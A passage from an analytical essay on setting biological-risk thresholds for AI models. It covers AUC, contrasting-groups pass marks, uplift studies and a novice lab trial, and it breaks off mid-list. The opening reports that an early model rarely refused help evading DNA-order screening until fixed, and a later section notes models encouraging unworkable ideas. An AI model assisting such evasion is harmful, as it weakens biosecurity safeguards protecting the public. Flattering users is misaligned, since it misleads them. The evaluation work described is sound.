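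After a developer decides to act, much depends on whether its safeguards work. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts in a SecureBio test, while the best models refuse over 90%. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), its latest assessment for OpenAI, found no distinct step change in biological capability. Its most consequential finding was that an early version of the model rarely refused requests to help evade the screening of DNA orders when OpenAI's separate biological filters were switched off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request, and released the model on 17 November 2026.

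## Why a correct ranking does not fix a threshold

Like OpenAI, Shanghai AI Lab has drawn lines at expert scores. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A yellow rating calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and a red one for suspending development or deployment. In biology, the laboratory set its "yellow lines" at expert baselines as a warning, without claiming that danger starts there. It could not rule out that most of the models it tested belonged in the yellow zone, but it said that any further claim would need detailed threat modelling.

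A short proof shows that the expert score couldn't have identified where danger starts, even if the test had ranked every group perfectly.

### Three curves through the same scores

Let s be a model's score on a hazard test, in per cent, and let h(s) be the added risk from releasing a model with that score. The harm threshold is the score t at which h(t) equals the tolerance, T. As before, novices score 5%, experts 22% and the model 44%.

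These three numbers are scores, not values of h. To relate them to h, we have to assume that a higher score means more of the relevant skill and that more skill in a model means more risk. Under those assumptions, h rises with s, but the order of the groups supports no stronger conclusion. Even that conclusion is generous, because h would be flat if lack of the skill had never held an attacker back.

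Now pick any score t above zero and define

h(s) = T × s ÷ t

This function rises with s and equals T exactly when s = t. It is consistent with all the observed scores, because the scores carry no information about risk. We could have picked any t, so every possible threshold is compatible with the same ranking.

The table shows three such curves, with the tolerance set at one extra chance in 10,000 of an attack each year. The last three columns give the added risk, in chances per 10,000, from a model that scores like a novice, an expert, or the model in the example.

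| Curve | Reaches the tolerance at | Risk at 5% | Risk at 22% | Risk at 44% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 15% | 0.33 | 1.47 | 2.93 |
| Middle | 33% | 0.15 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Shallow | 80% | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.55 |

If the steep curve is right, a model that equals the experts is already too dangerous. If the middle curve is right, an expert-level model is acceptable but the 44% model isn't. If the shallow curve is right, both are acceptable by a wide margin. A developer that restricts models that score 22% or higher would act too late in the first case and too early in the other two.

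Straight lines through zero are the easy case, because one good measurement of the added risk at one score would fix the whole line. Real curves may bend, though. If risk stayed close to zero up to a score of 50% and then climbed steeply, a measurement at 44% would greatly understate the risk from a model that scores 60%.

Testing more groups of people wouldn't help much either. Suppose the shallow curve is right and the threshold is at 80%. If we added undergraduates, doctoral students and heads of laboratories to the comparison, they might rank in the expected order, but all of them would probably score far below 80%. GPT-5.5 has already outscored every virologist who took the VCT, so the threshold may lie above the score of every human group tested so far, and a model may reach it first.

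*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that thresholds for misuse should instead start from expected harm and work back to capabilities. It proposes a minimum threshold for cyber risk, though with important quantitative uncertainties. For biology, it finds less data and names experts' estimates of the uplift at each stage of an attack as a key missing input, which means that h, in the notation used here, is missing.

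Even if we knew h exactly, we would still need T. Education researchers faced this problem in the 1970s. Block, for example, proposed plotting pupils' later success against their test scores and reading the pass mark off the curve. Shepard (1980), in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, points out that this would work if the curve had a sudden step, but that steps are rare. When the curve rises gradually, someone still has to decide how much later success is good enough.

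### What the area under the ROC curve leaves out

The proof used only group averages. Researchers usually use a better measure of how well a test separates two groups, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. To draw the curve, they plot the share of experts who reach each possible cut score against the share of novices who reach it. The AUC is 0.5 for a test that does no better than chance and 1 for a test that separates the groups perfectly.

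The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen expert outscores a randomly chosen novice. Suppose three novices score 2%, 5% and 8%, and three experts score 7%, 22% and 37%. The averages are still 5% and 22%. The expert scores higher in eight of the nine possible expert-novice pairs, all except the expert with 7% and the novice with 8%, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. *Translational biomarker discovery in clinical metabolomics*, a tutorial for medical researchers, gives a rough guide that rates this as "good" and anything from 0.9 up as "excellent".

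Now square all the scores. The novices have 4, 25 and 64, and the experts have 49, 484 and 1,369. The gaps look completely different, but the weakest expert still loses to the strongest novice and wins every other comparison, so the AUC is still 8/9. *proxymate* (2026) gives the general proof, which takes one line. If g is any strictly increasing function, E an expert's score and N a novice's, then g(E) > g(N) exactly when E > N, and so

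P[g(E) > g(N)] = P[E > N]

Each of the three risk curves is a strictly increasing function of the score. If we convert the six scores into added risk by using the steep curve, the AUC is 0.89. If we use the shallow curve, it is also 0.89. So a study of how well the test separates novices from experts can't favour one curve over another, however many people take part. (A curve with a flat stretch is an exception, because it turns different scores into equal risks, and the ties can change the AUC. But to spot the ties we would already have to know the risks.)

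Statisticians distinguish discrimination, how well a model ranks cases, from calibration, how closely its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes a model that gives just under 50% to every negative case and just over 50% to every positive one. It ranks the cases perfectly, but its numbers are useless as probabilities. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) concludes that AUC is unsuitable as an overall measure of performance because it ignores calibration. Setting a harm threshold requires calibration, since we want to know how much risk goes with a given score.

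Even perfect separation between novices and experts leaves the threshold undetermined. If every novice scores below 10% and every expert above 18%, any cut score between the two classifies everyone correctly, so the groups give no reason to prefer 11% to 17%. On the steep curve, the choice matters because a model scoring 16% already exceeds the tolerance but would pass under a cut at 17%. A wider gap between the groups makes the problem worse in one respect, because more cut scores then separate them equally well.

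### How examiners get pass marks from groups

Examiners may find all this odd, because they derive pass marks from groups routinely. They use the contrasting-groups method, which works like this:

1. Judges who know the candidates' work, but not their test scores, sort them into people who are good enough and people who aren't.
2. Everyone takes the test.
3. The examiner draws the two groups' scores as two overlapping curves.
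4. The pass mark goes where the curves cross, which puts as few people as possible on the wrong side.
5. If one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the examiner moves the mark up or down.

Shepard calls the method "analogous to Known Groups validation". If examiners can use two groups to set a pass mark, it seems hazard testers should be able to do the same with novices and experts.

Surgeons already set pass marks by comparing novices and experts. Jørgensen, Konge and Subhi (2018) recalculated the results of several such studies in *Contrasting groups’ standard setting for consequences analysis in validity studies*. In one study, 11 trainees and 10 experienced doctors performed colonoscopies on a model of the colon, and an automated tool scored them. For each case, the researchers set the pass mark at the score where the two groups' distribution curves crossed. On one case, the trainees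 averaged 93 points and the doctors 460. The pass mark was 235, and one trainee passed and no doctor failed. On another case, the averages were 41 and 107, the pass mark was 93, and seven of the ten doctors failed.

Small groups are part of the problem. When Jørgensen and colleagues estimated the failure rate from the fitted curve instead of a direct count, they got 45% rather than 70%. They recommend that researchers report both figures, though they admit that a fitted curve can't make up for a small sample. The VCT's expert baseline of three dozen virologists is larger than most of the groups they examined but still small.

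The more basic limit is that someone has to supply the standard that the method turns into a score. In surgery, the two groups already reflect that standard, because it is reasonable to say beforehand that complete novices shouldn't pass and experienced doctors should. For a hazard test, the equivalent groups would be models that add more than the tolerated risk and models that don't, sorted by some evidence other than the test. We don't have those groups. Novices and experts differ in training, so the point where their curves cross would be a reasonable pass mark for virologists, since it separates scores typical of trained people from scores typical of untrained people.

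Another education researcher, Berk, tried to set a cutoff without judges. He compared pupils who had received instruction in a subject with pupils who had not, which is very close to comparing experts with novices. Shepard concludes that there is still no "true" standard, because the best cutoff depends on how little the uninstructed pupils know and on how long and how good the instruction was. Similarly, a hazard tester who recruits biology students as novices will get a higher crossing point than one who recruits accountants, even though the models are equally dangerous in both cases.

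Even when judges do the sorting, the result depends on who is available to be sorted. Shepard recounts that New Jersey used the method for an eleventh-grade mathematics test and got a pass mark that every pupil reached. This may be because the weakest pupils had already dropped out, so the teachers' "nonmasters" were really borderline cases. A developer that sorted only its own recent models might have a similar problem, because few of them would be clearly harmless.

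*Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards* (Tappan, Freeland and colleagues, 2025) found that two methods gave different pass marks for the same test. Assessors used a 48-item checklist to mark 85 physiotherapy students on helping a patient move in bed. They also gave each student an overall pass or fail, and 73 passed and 12 failed. From these two groups, the contrasting-groups method gave a pass mark of 83.3%. The Angoff method, in which judges estimate how a barely competent student would do on each item, gave 67.8%. Of the 92 students in an earlier class, 66 would have passed by the first standard and 91 by the second.

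Tappan and colleagues then checked what the assessors had been responding to. Students' scores on 14 safety items strongly predicted whether they passed overall, although the estimate of the association's strength was very imprecise. After the researchers adjusted for safety, the total score had no statistically significant association with passing. The method had therefore set a pass mark on the total score using groups that assessors seem to have sorted mainly by safety. A hazard test could have the same flaw if most of its questions distinguish experts from novices but only a few concern anything that would stop an attacker.

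Zieky and Perie say that judges should normally assess people's skills at the time of the test, but that if the test is meant to predict something, they should wait and judge the outcome. If a test predicts success in a training course, for example, they should judge people at the end of the course. A hazard test is meant to predict harm, so by this rule we would have to wait and see which models helped somebody cause it. The alternative is to find a safer outcome that can stand in for the harm, which requires studies that go well beyond ranking groups.

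### How costs and base rates move the cut

Suppose we solved all of these problems and had two correctly sorted groups of models. The harmless ones average 10 on some test, the dangerous ones average 30, and scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8. A randomly chosen dangerous model would outscore a randomly chosen harmless one about 96% of the time. That is excellent separation, but we would still have to decide where to set the threshold.

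With F and M standing for the costs of a false alarm and a missed danger, as before, the expected cost per model at a cut score c is

F × (share of models that are harmless) × (chance that a harmless model scores c or more)
\+ M × (share of models that are dangerous) × (chance that a dangerous model scores below c)

Raising c slightly saves some false alarms and adds some misses. The best cut is where the two effects balance. At any score c, the height of the dangerous group's curve divided by the height of the harmless group's curve is e^((c − 20)/3.2), where 20 is the midpoint between the averages and 3.2 is 8² ÷ (30 − 10). Setting this ratio equal to the ratio of weighted costs and taking logarithms gives

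best cut = 20 + 3.2 × ln[(F × share harmless) ÷ (M × share dangerous)]

The separation between the groups is identical in every row of this table:

| Situation | Best cut | Harmless models flagged | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs, equal shares | 20 | 11% | 11% |
| A miss costs 100 times as much, equal shares | 5 | 72% | 0.1% |
| Equal costs, 1% of models dangerous | 35 | 0.1% | 72% |
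| A miss costs 100 times as much, 1% dangerous | 20 | 11% | 11% |

The best cut of 5 is below the harmless models' average score, and the best cut of 35 is above the dangerous models' average. So we can't assume that the best cut lies between the two averages. In the last row, the harm from a miss and the rarity of dangerous models almost exactly cancel out.

Missing 72% of the dangerous models results from treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If 100 of 10,000 tested models were dangerous, a cut at 20 would catch 89 of them but also flag about 1,050 harmless ones, or nearly 12 false alarms for every catch. That cut would be a terrible choice if a false alarm were as bad as a miss. Hardly anyone believes this about biological weapons, so the calculation has to include how bad each mistake is relative to the other.

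Medicine has long used the same reasoning. *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C* applies a rule, which it credits to Metz, to liver-stiffness scans. Under this rule, the best cut-off is where the slope of the ROC curve equals (harm ÷ benefit) × (1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence. The researchers calculated a separate cut-off for each of six scenarios. In veterinary medicine, *Bayesian Receiver Operating Characteristic Estimation of Multiple Tests*, on tuberculosis in Chadian cattle, selects cut-offs once by separation alone and once by a formula that includes the disease's prevalence and the relative cost of a missed diagnosis.

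Shepard doubts that officials can supply the numbers. They will know that one mistake is worse than the other, but not whether it is 1.5 or 3 times as bad, so she advises them to try several ratios and see how much the result changes. In this example, raising the ratio from 2 to 3 lowers the best cut by only 1.3 points. But each tenfold difference in the ratio moves the cut by about 7 points, over a third of the distance between the two groups, and people who disagree about pandemics could easily differ by a factor of ten or more.

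Wherever the cutoff falls, a model just above it will be almost indistinguishable from one just below it. This problem gets worse when a decision depends on several tests, as Kroc and Olvera Astivia (2021) show in *The Importance of Thinking Multivariately When Setting Subscale Cutoff Scores*. They counted a person as unreliably classified if any score fell within a fifth of a standard deviation of the cutoff. With one test, this applied to about 9% of people; with two unrelated tests, 16%; and with four, up to 25%. Strong correlation between the tests reduces the problem, and biology tests probably do correlate, but classifications such as "exceeded three of four expert baselines" still call for caution because one or two answers can change the count.

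Developers can still use cut scores. Shepard describes how Glass concluded that every method of setting pass marks was arbitrary and that examiners should avoid them, while Popham replied that a standard can rest on judgement without being capricious. Others added that a flawed standard is better than none. Shepard accepts this last argument only if someone will make pass-or-fail decisions anyway and the benefits outweigh the mistakes. The first condition clearly holds for AI developers, who have to decide whether to release each model. In James and Stone's *Standard Setting, Cut-Scores, and Incorrect Decisions*, Stone argues that setting a standard is an evaluative decision which measurement can only assist. A developer may therefore have good reasons to put a cut score at 22%, but those reasons will concern costs and likely dangers, and the fact that experts scored 22% can't replace them.

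### What it means to beat 94% of virologists

Psychologists distinguish norm-referenced from criterion-referenced scores, which helps in interpreting the VCT's best-known result. A norm-referenced score gives a person's position relative to other people, such as "faster than 94% of the runners". A criterion-referenced score, as defined in *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (2020), describes what someone with that score can be expected to do or know, such as "can run five kilometres without stopping".

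The claim that o3 "outperforms 94% of expert virologists" is norm-referenced, meaning that it depends on who else took the test. If SecureBio had recruited only doctoral students, o3 might have outscored all of them, and if it had recruited only heads of leading laboratories, o3 might have outscored 70%. Neither change would affect the information o3 could provide or what anyone could do with the model.

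The 43.8% score is harder to classify. It isn't norm-referenced, because it doesn't depend on who else took the test. But it would measure the share of virology problems o3 can solve only if the questions were a fair sample of such problems, and the test's makers deliberately removed questions that non-experts could answer. Stone suggests that anyone who moves a pass mark should be able to complete the sentence "If I reduce the score to X, I am giving up mastery of Y". We can't fill in Y from an exact-match percentage. A model at 44% got more questions completely right than a model at 34%, but we don't know which laboratory problems only the first can solve.

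A harm threshold has to be criterion-referenced. We need a statement such as "novices who use a model with this score complete the task one time in five", followed by an estimate of how that changes the risk. If every virologist became twice as skilled overnight, o3's percentile among them would fall sharply, but o3 would help a novice as much as before.

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) recommends that AI testing in general move towards criterion-referenced measures, because norms need a stable population and AI models change too fast to form one. It also warns that criterion-referenced measures require a much better understanding of what is being measured. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to combine the advantages of criteria and norms. It starts with scales that rate test questions by how much they demand of abilities such as quantitative reasoning,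 then ties those scales to human performance. This could produce much more informative statements about what models can do, but inferring risk from ability would still require a further step.

Norms can still inform a threshold. Zieky and Perie argue that all cut scores ultimately rest on them, because our idea of what people should be able to do depends on what people can do. For example, nobody would set a physical education standard that required a three-minute mile. An expert baseline is informative for the same reason, since we know a good deal about what virologists can do, including planning and carrying out difficult laboratory work. But the harm depends on what strangers could achieve with a virologist's advice, and no test score can establish that premise of the expert-adviser argument.

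### What a known-groups comparison does establish

If experts outscore novices, the test measures something that experts have more of. It is probably the intended skill, but the comparison alone can't confirm this because the groups differ in many ways. A quiz on virology journal titles would also separate them, perhaps with a higher AUC than the VCT.

Without knowing where the harm threshold is, a developer can still use a test that passes this check to compare successive models or to choose which ones to put through an expensive laboratory study. A very low score can also be reassuring, under the conditions already described.

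A failed check would be much more informative. If the experts in the invented test had scored 5%, the same as the novices, the questions might not measure the skill, the answer key might be wrong, the questions might be too hard for anyone, or the supposed experts might not have been experts in this subject. Until the tester found out which, the model's 44% would be uninterpretable. Rescaling the scores without changing their order would not fix the test, because the experts would still rank no higher than the novices. *proxymate* recommends replacing a measure that can't rank cases correctly instead of trying to correct it. Low scores would be uninterpretable too, so a developer that had released models because they did badly on the test would need to test them again with a different one.

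## Does a model's score predict what its users can do?

The expert-adviser argument assumes that novices can get a model's advice and use it. A standalone score can't confirm this, because nobody uses the model during the test. The most detailed evidence comes from the February 2026 uplift study by Zhang and colleagues, in which novices worked on difficult biology problems with and without AI models. All the work took place on computers.

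### How the uplift study worked

The 57 participants reported little or no experience with complex biological experiments. Ten came mostly from non-scientific fields such as English, film and communications. Over two months, these ten answered written questions, doing one task with models and the next without. Because each of these ten worked under both conditions, differences in ability between them can't explain much of the result. The other 47 had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to work with or without models, usually on a single coding task.

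People in the assisted condition could use Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other models, and compare their answers. They could also request one report an hour from Gemini Deep Research, which writes reports from web sources. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the study, and only 11% of participants used it.

| Test | Format | Questions or tasks | Time limit for each |
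|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Select all true statements | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| HPCT | Select all true statements | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | Select all true statements | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench, on practical biology research | Select one answer | 28 | 1.5 hours |
| World-Class Biology | Short written answers | 20 | 6 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam, on hard academic questions | Short answers | 18 | 4 hours |
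| ABC-Bench, on biological software | Coding | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | Planning and coding in six parts | 1 | 13 hours |

The design has some weaknesses. The ten people who answered written questions alternated between conditions in a fixed order, and they knew which condition they were in. Most were paid by the hour with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave them little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to persist with a hard question when they had no model to ask. Some participants had experience in evaluating models or writing prompts, so they may have used the models better than most novices would. One control participant mentioned drawing on past laboratory work, so not all of them were complete beginners.

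### How large a fourfold gain is

Novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" than novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which compares odds (correct answers divided by wrong ones) rather than accuracy. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high.

The same odds ratio can describe very different gains. If the control group had scored 50%, an odds ratio of 4.16 would put the assisted group at 81%, a gain of 31 points. With a control score of 5%, the ends of the confidence interval correspond to assisted scores of about 12% and 27%.

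The scores on individual tests are easier to interpret:

| Test | Control | Assisted | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 23 points |
| HPCT | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 31 points |
| ABC-Bench, DNA-fragment task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 61 points |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −5 points |

The VCT shows more uplift than the HPCT if we use ratios, and less if we use differences. Both measures are valid, but a ratio becomes unstable when the control score is close to zero. Two people attempted each of the 60 VCT questions. If only one of them had models, the control group's 5.1% represents about three correct answers. Two more correct answers in that group would have lowered the ratio from 5.4 to 3.3, and one fewer would have raised it to about 8.

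The ratio also depends on the VCT excluding questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. If the makers had kept 60 such questions and everyone in both groups had answered them correctly, the control group would have scored about 53% and the assisted group about 64%. The ratio would then have been 1.2, even though the people, the models and the help the models gave were the same.

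Exact-match scoring increases the ratio further. In the earlier illustration with six independent statements per question, novices who judge 61% of statements correctly score 5.1%, and those who judge 81% correctly score 27.7%. The models would have roughly halved the novices' errors, from 39 per hundred statements to 19. That is a big improvement, but it's no reason to think that five times as many novices could solve a given laboratory problem.

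In Long-Form Virology, the assisted group did slightly worse than the control group, though the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because they gave everyone the published paper the task was based on, so nobody had to find it. If they are right, a model helps someone much less when they already have the key source, and a threat model should specify what the attacker starts with.

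### Assisted novices against unaided experts

Assisted novices outscored the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline, including the VCT and the HPCT, but scored below them on the MBCT.

| Test | Experts, no model | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22.2% | 27.7% | 43.8% (o3, full test) |
| HPCT | 31.0% | 41.3% | 41.1% (average of several models) |
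| MBCT | 32.5% | 25.3% | 49.2% |

We can be fairly confident that the models helped the novices, but not that the novices overtook the experts. If half of the VCT answers came from each condition, the novices' 27.7% is based on about 60 answers, which gives a 95% margin of error of around 11 points. The experts' 22.2% is well within that margin, but the control group's 5.1% is far outside it. On the HPCT and the MBCT, with about 40 answers each, the margin is around 14 points and again includes the experts' average. These margins are probably too narrow, because they treat every answer as independent when ten people supplied them all.

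Unequal time limits also complicate the comparison between novices and experts. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to 90 minutes on the VCT, the HPCT and the MBCT. Assisted novices improved with time on most tests, including the HPCT, so part of their lead over experts on that test may come from the longer limit.

Participants had to submit their best guess every 30 minutes, so the researchers could make a fairer comparison by using the novices' 30-minute scores and the experts' final ones. It's harder to know how the experts would have done with 90 minutes. The control group's scores barely changed with extra time, but experts know what to look for and might well have used the extra hour better.

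None of this affects the uplift figures, because both groups of novices had the same time limits. Long limits are also more realistic for an attacker, who could spend months on a problem, but they would be equally realistic for an expert. A half-hour test is weak evidence of what a virologist could work out in a week.

The experts also worked without models. Measuring what a model adds to expertise would require a fourth group, experts with models, which this study didn't have. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic found PhD-level biologists wrote better plans for complex virology experiments, and much faster, with its models than with the internet alone. All the plans still contained errors that would have made the experiments fail.

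*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, would make such comparisons easier to check. Under this standard, developers should report how many people supplied a human baseline, what qualifications they had, and how they were recruited. Developers should also describe the test conditions, including the resources people could use, and any differences between the human test and the model's. If the baseline is neither the mean nor the same statistic as the model's score, they should briefly justify the choice. OpenAI's use of an expert at about the 80th percentile would need such a justification. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of reference, such as earlier models' scores.

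Reporting the differences in how the two groups were tested doesn't remove them. To compare assisted novices with experts properly, researchers would need to give both groups the same questions, time and scoring rule, with enough people in each group to measure a gap of five or ten points. They would also need to let some of the experts use the models.

### Why novices scored lower than their models

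Novices would often have scored higher by copying a model's answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model they used most, scores 37.6% on the full VCT by itself, 10 points more than the novices scored with access to several models. On LAB-Bench, models alone scored 60.5%, compared with 42.2% for novices assisted by models.

Developers cannot predict users' assisted score by taking a fixed share of the model's standalone score, because that share varied between tests. Novices scored about half as high as the models on the MBCT and about 70% as high on LAB-Bench, and they matched the average model on the HPCT.

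On Humanity's Last Exam, participants using models scored 27.8%, against 21.1% for the best model alone and 10.7% for the average one. I wouldn't put much weight on this apparent evidence that people and models achieve more together than either could alone, because a few participants found the exact questions posted online and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early.

The usual shortfall occurred partly because novices overruled good answers. About 83% tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed doubt about which model to believe when answers differed. A novice who checks an answer but can't judge the evidence may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

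Novices were also overconfident. When participants reported 100% confidence, those with assistance were right about 45% of the time and the control group about 35%. In the Hindustan Times article, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied the history of bioweapons programmes, says people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. The article also reports that Anthropic's models tended to encourage experts who proposed unworkable ideas. A standalone test can't reveal this tendency because it doesn't include users proposing ideas.

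Refusals seem to have mattered less. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of assisted participants gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it comes mostly from an automated analysis of participants' notes, and the suggested topics for those notes didn't mention safeguards. Someone who met a refusal but didn't write about it would count as having had no difficulty. The analysis was also noisy, since it recorded model refusals for 22% of control participants, who had no models to use.

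Scale AI, which ran the study with SecureBio and university researchers, concludes that "model capability alone does not determine risk", because so much depends on how people use a model. That seems right, but on a written test, a model's standalone score is still a reasonable guess at what a well-practised user could achieve. Users may learn to trust better models, and a novice who copied the model's answers would score about as well as the model.

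### When users have to describe the problem themselves

About 80% of assisted participants on the VCT asked models for direct answers, for instance by pasting in the question. Pasting works because the question writer has already described the experiment, picked out the relevant details and listed the possible answers. Someone whose own experiment had failed would have to decide what to tell the model, and might leave out the detail that explains the failure.

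A large medical trial shows how much can go wrong at this stage. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain everyday medical scenarios and asked what kind of care each scenario called for and which conditions might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the right kind of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a search engine or a trusted health website.

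Given the full scenarios, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people using models. The models alone chose the right care 56.3% of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group.

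Bean and colleagues could see where the models' knowledge got lost:

1. With the whole scenario in front of them, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time.
2. In conversations with users, they named one about 69% of the time. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information.
3. Users included a relevant condition in their final answers less than 35% of the time.

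The largest loss came at the last step, when users chose which conditions to list. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. The conditions that users listed were correct 39% of the time, so users picked out the good suggestions only slightly better than chance. The models also contributed to the errors by giving inconsistent advice. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

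Standard benchmarks didn't predict these failures. The researchers selected 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions and found almost no relationship between a model's scores on them and its users' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

The researchers also replaced the human participants with a language model that played a patient, a method that would spare hazard testers from recruiting people. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results showed no relationship to how difficult real people found each scenario.

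We shouldn't apply these results directly to biological weapons. The trial ran from August to October 2024 with models that are long out of date, and Bean and colleagues say newer ones may do better, though they don't know whether users would benefit. Participants earned £2.25 each, while the novices in the biology study earned $28 an hour or more and could spend hours on a question. A determined attacker would probably be more patient than someone filling in an online survey. The control group was also hard to beat because people know something about common illnesses and can look them up on reliable websites, whereas very few know how to troubleshoot a virology experiment.

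The two studies are consistent, because a model can help a great deal when the user has a well-written question and little other help, and not at all when the user has to describe the problem and already has good alternatives. Neither study measured the situation of an attacker in a laboratory, who would also have to describe the problem but would have fewer good alternatives.

Even experts can do worse with a model's help than the model does alone. Bean and colleagues cite two studies in which this happened. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it. In the other, doctors made only marginally better diagnoses when they used a language model.

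### Equal scores with unequal meanings

Even a perfectly fair comparison between assisted novices and experts would leave a problem of interpretation. Psychologists who compare groups on a test rely on measurement invariance, the requirement that a score mean the same thing for different kinds of test-taker. More precisely, people with the same amount of a skill should have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to:

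P(score | skill, group) = P(score | skill)

An arithmetic test full of long word problems would violate this requirement if some pupils were still learning English. Those pupils would score lower than fluent classmates who were equally good at arithmetic. If one of them got the same score as a fluent classmate, the pupil learning English would probably be better at arithmetic.

On the VCT, the groups are unaided virologists and novices with models. If we want to measure a person's own ability to troubleshoot virology experiments, measurement invariance clearly fails. A novice can reach 28% by pasting questions into a model without understanding any of them, while a virologist who scores 22% has to know a good deal about virology.

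We could treat the novice and the model as a single test-taker, whose skill is whatever the two can do together. We could then fairly say that the pair solves written virology problems about as well as a virologist. That is enough for some purposes. If an attacker lacked only the answer to one well-defined written question, it wouldn't matter whether the attacker understood the answer or copied it.

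Virologists learn to answer troubleshooting questions during the same years that they learn to handle cells, notice contamination and judge whether a result looks wrong. An expert's written score therefore comes with other abilities that the test doesn't measure. A model raises a novice's written score without those years of training, so we can't assume that the novice has those abilities too. A virologist who scores 22% may be far more capable in a laboratory than a novice who scores 28% with a model's help.

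We can't assume a model that scores "at expert level" on a test can do everything else an expert can.

Researchers can look for some violations of measurement invariance in the test data. They match people from two groups who have similar total scores, then check whether one group does better on particular questions. For example, experts might get 22 of 100 questions right and assisted novices a completely different 28. Their totals would be similar even though the two groups were good at different things.

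But this check can miss the violation that matters most here. If a novice copied a virologist's answer sheet, no analysis of the answers could tell the two apart. We would have to watch them attempt something that wasn't on the test, such as a laboratory procedure. Virologists do this work routinely, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a laboratory trial, found that models did not substantially increase the number of novices who completed complex procedures.

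## Do gains on written tasks appear in the laboratory?

An attacker with perfect instructions would still need equipment, materials and practical skill. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) base the sceptics' case on this point in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review of the public evidence. They argue that finding information is usually an early stage of an attack, and that nobody is harmed until someone makes a dangerous agent and releases it. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and materials. They want researchers to study every stage of an attack. They also object to policymakers relying on tests of a model's knowledge that nobody has connected to physical harm. On this view, policymakers shouldn't base decisions on a VCT score alone.

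Part of the evidence Peppin and colleagues used is out of date. They drew on studies in which people planned attacks in writing. The two largest, by RAND (45 participants) and OpenAI (100 participants), found no statistically significant gain from giving people a model as well as internet access. Zhang and colleagues have since found large gains on written biology problems. But the argument about physical work doesn't depend on the older studies. Peppin and colleagues also call it irresponsible to dismiss the possibility that future models will add to the risk.

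The sceptics' argument works better for the absolute increase in risk than for the relative increase. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting into a laboratory, a 20% chance of finding the right advice and a 5% chance of doing the handwork well enough, and that these are independent. The chance of success is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000. If a model raises the chance of finding the right advice to 80%, the chance of success rises to 4 in 1,000. The increase is small because the other obstacles are as hard as before, but the risk has still quadrupled. To argue that models add almost nothing, a sceptic would also have to claim, for instance, that anyone who could manage the handwork would have found the advice anyway.

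Peppin and colleagues also stress tacit knowledge. One reply is that tacit knowledge includes more than manual skill, though people often equate the two. Text can't supply a baker's feel for dough. But the same baker may know that a loaf collapsed because the kitchen was too warm, which the recipe doesn't mention but one sentence can explain. A model could pass on that explanation. The VCT's makers wrote questions about failed experiments to test this explainable kind of knowledge.

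### The Active Site trial

Active Site ran the largest public trial of this kind in the summer of 2025, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A researcher who worked on it, writing for METR (2026), says it tested whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory tasks they couldn't otherwise do.

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. They averaged about 115 on a reasoning test with a population average of 100, so they were not a random sample of the public. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning their group.

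Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 sessions of four hours each. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no technical instruction. The researchers told them what to achieve and left them to work out how, with unlimited attempts. There were five tasks:

- pipetting
- cell culture
- molecular cloning
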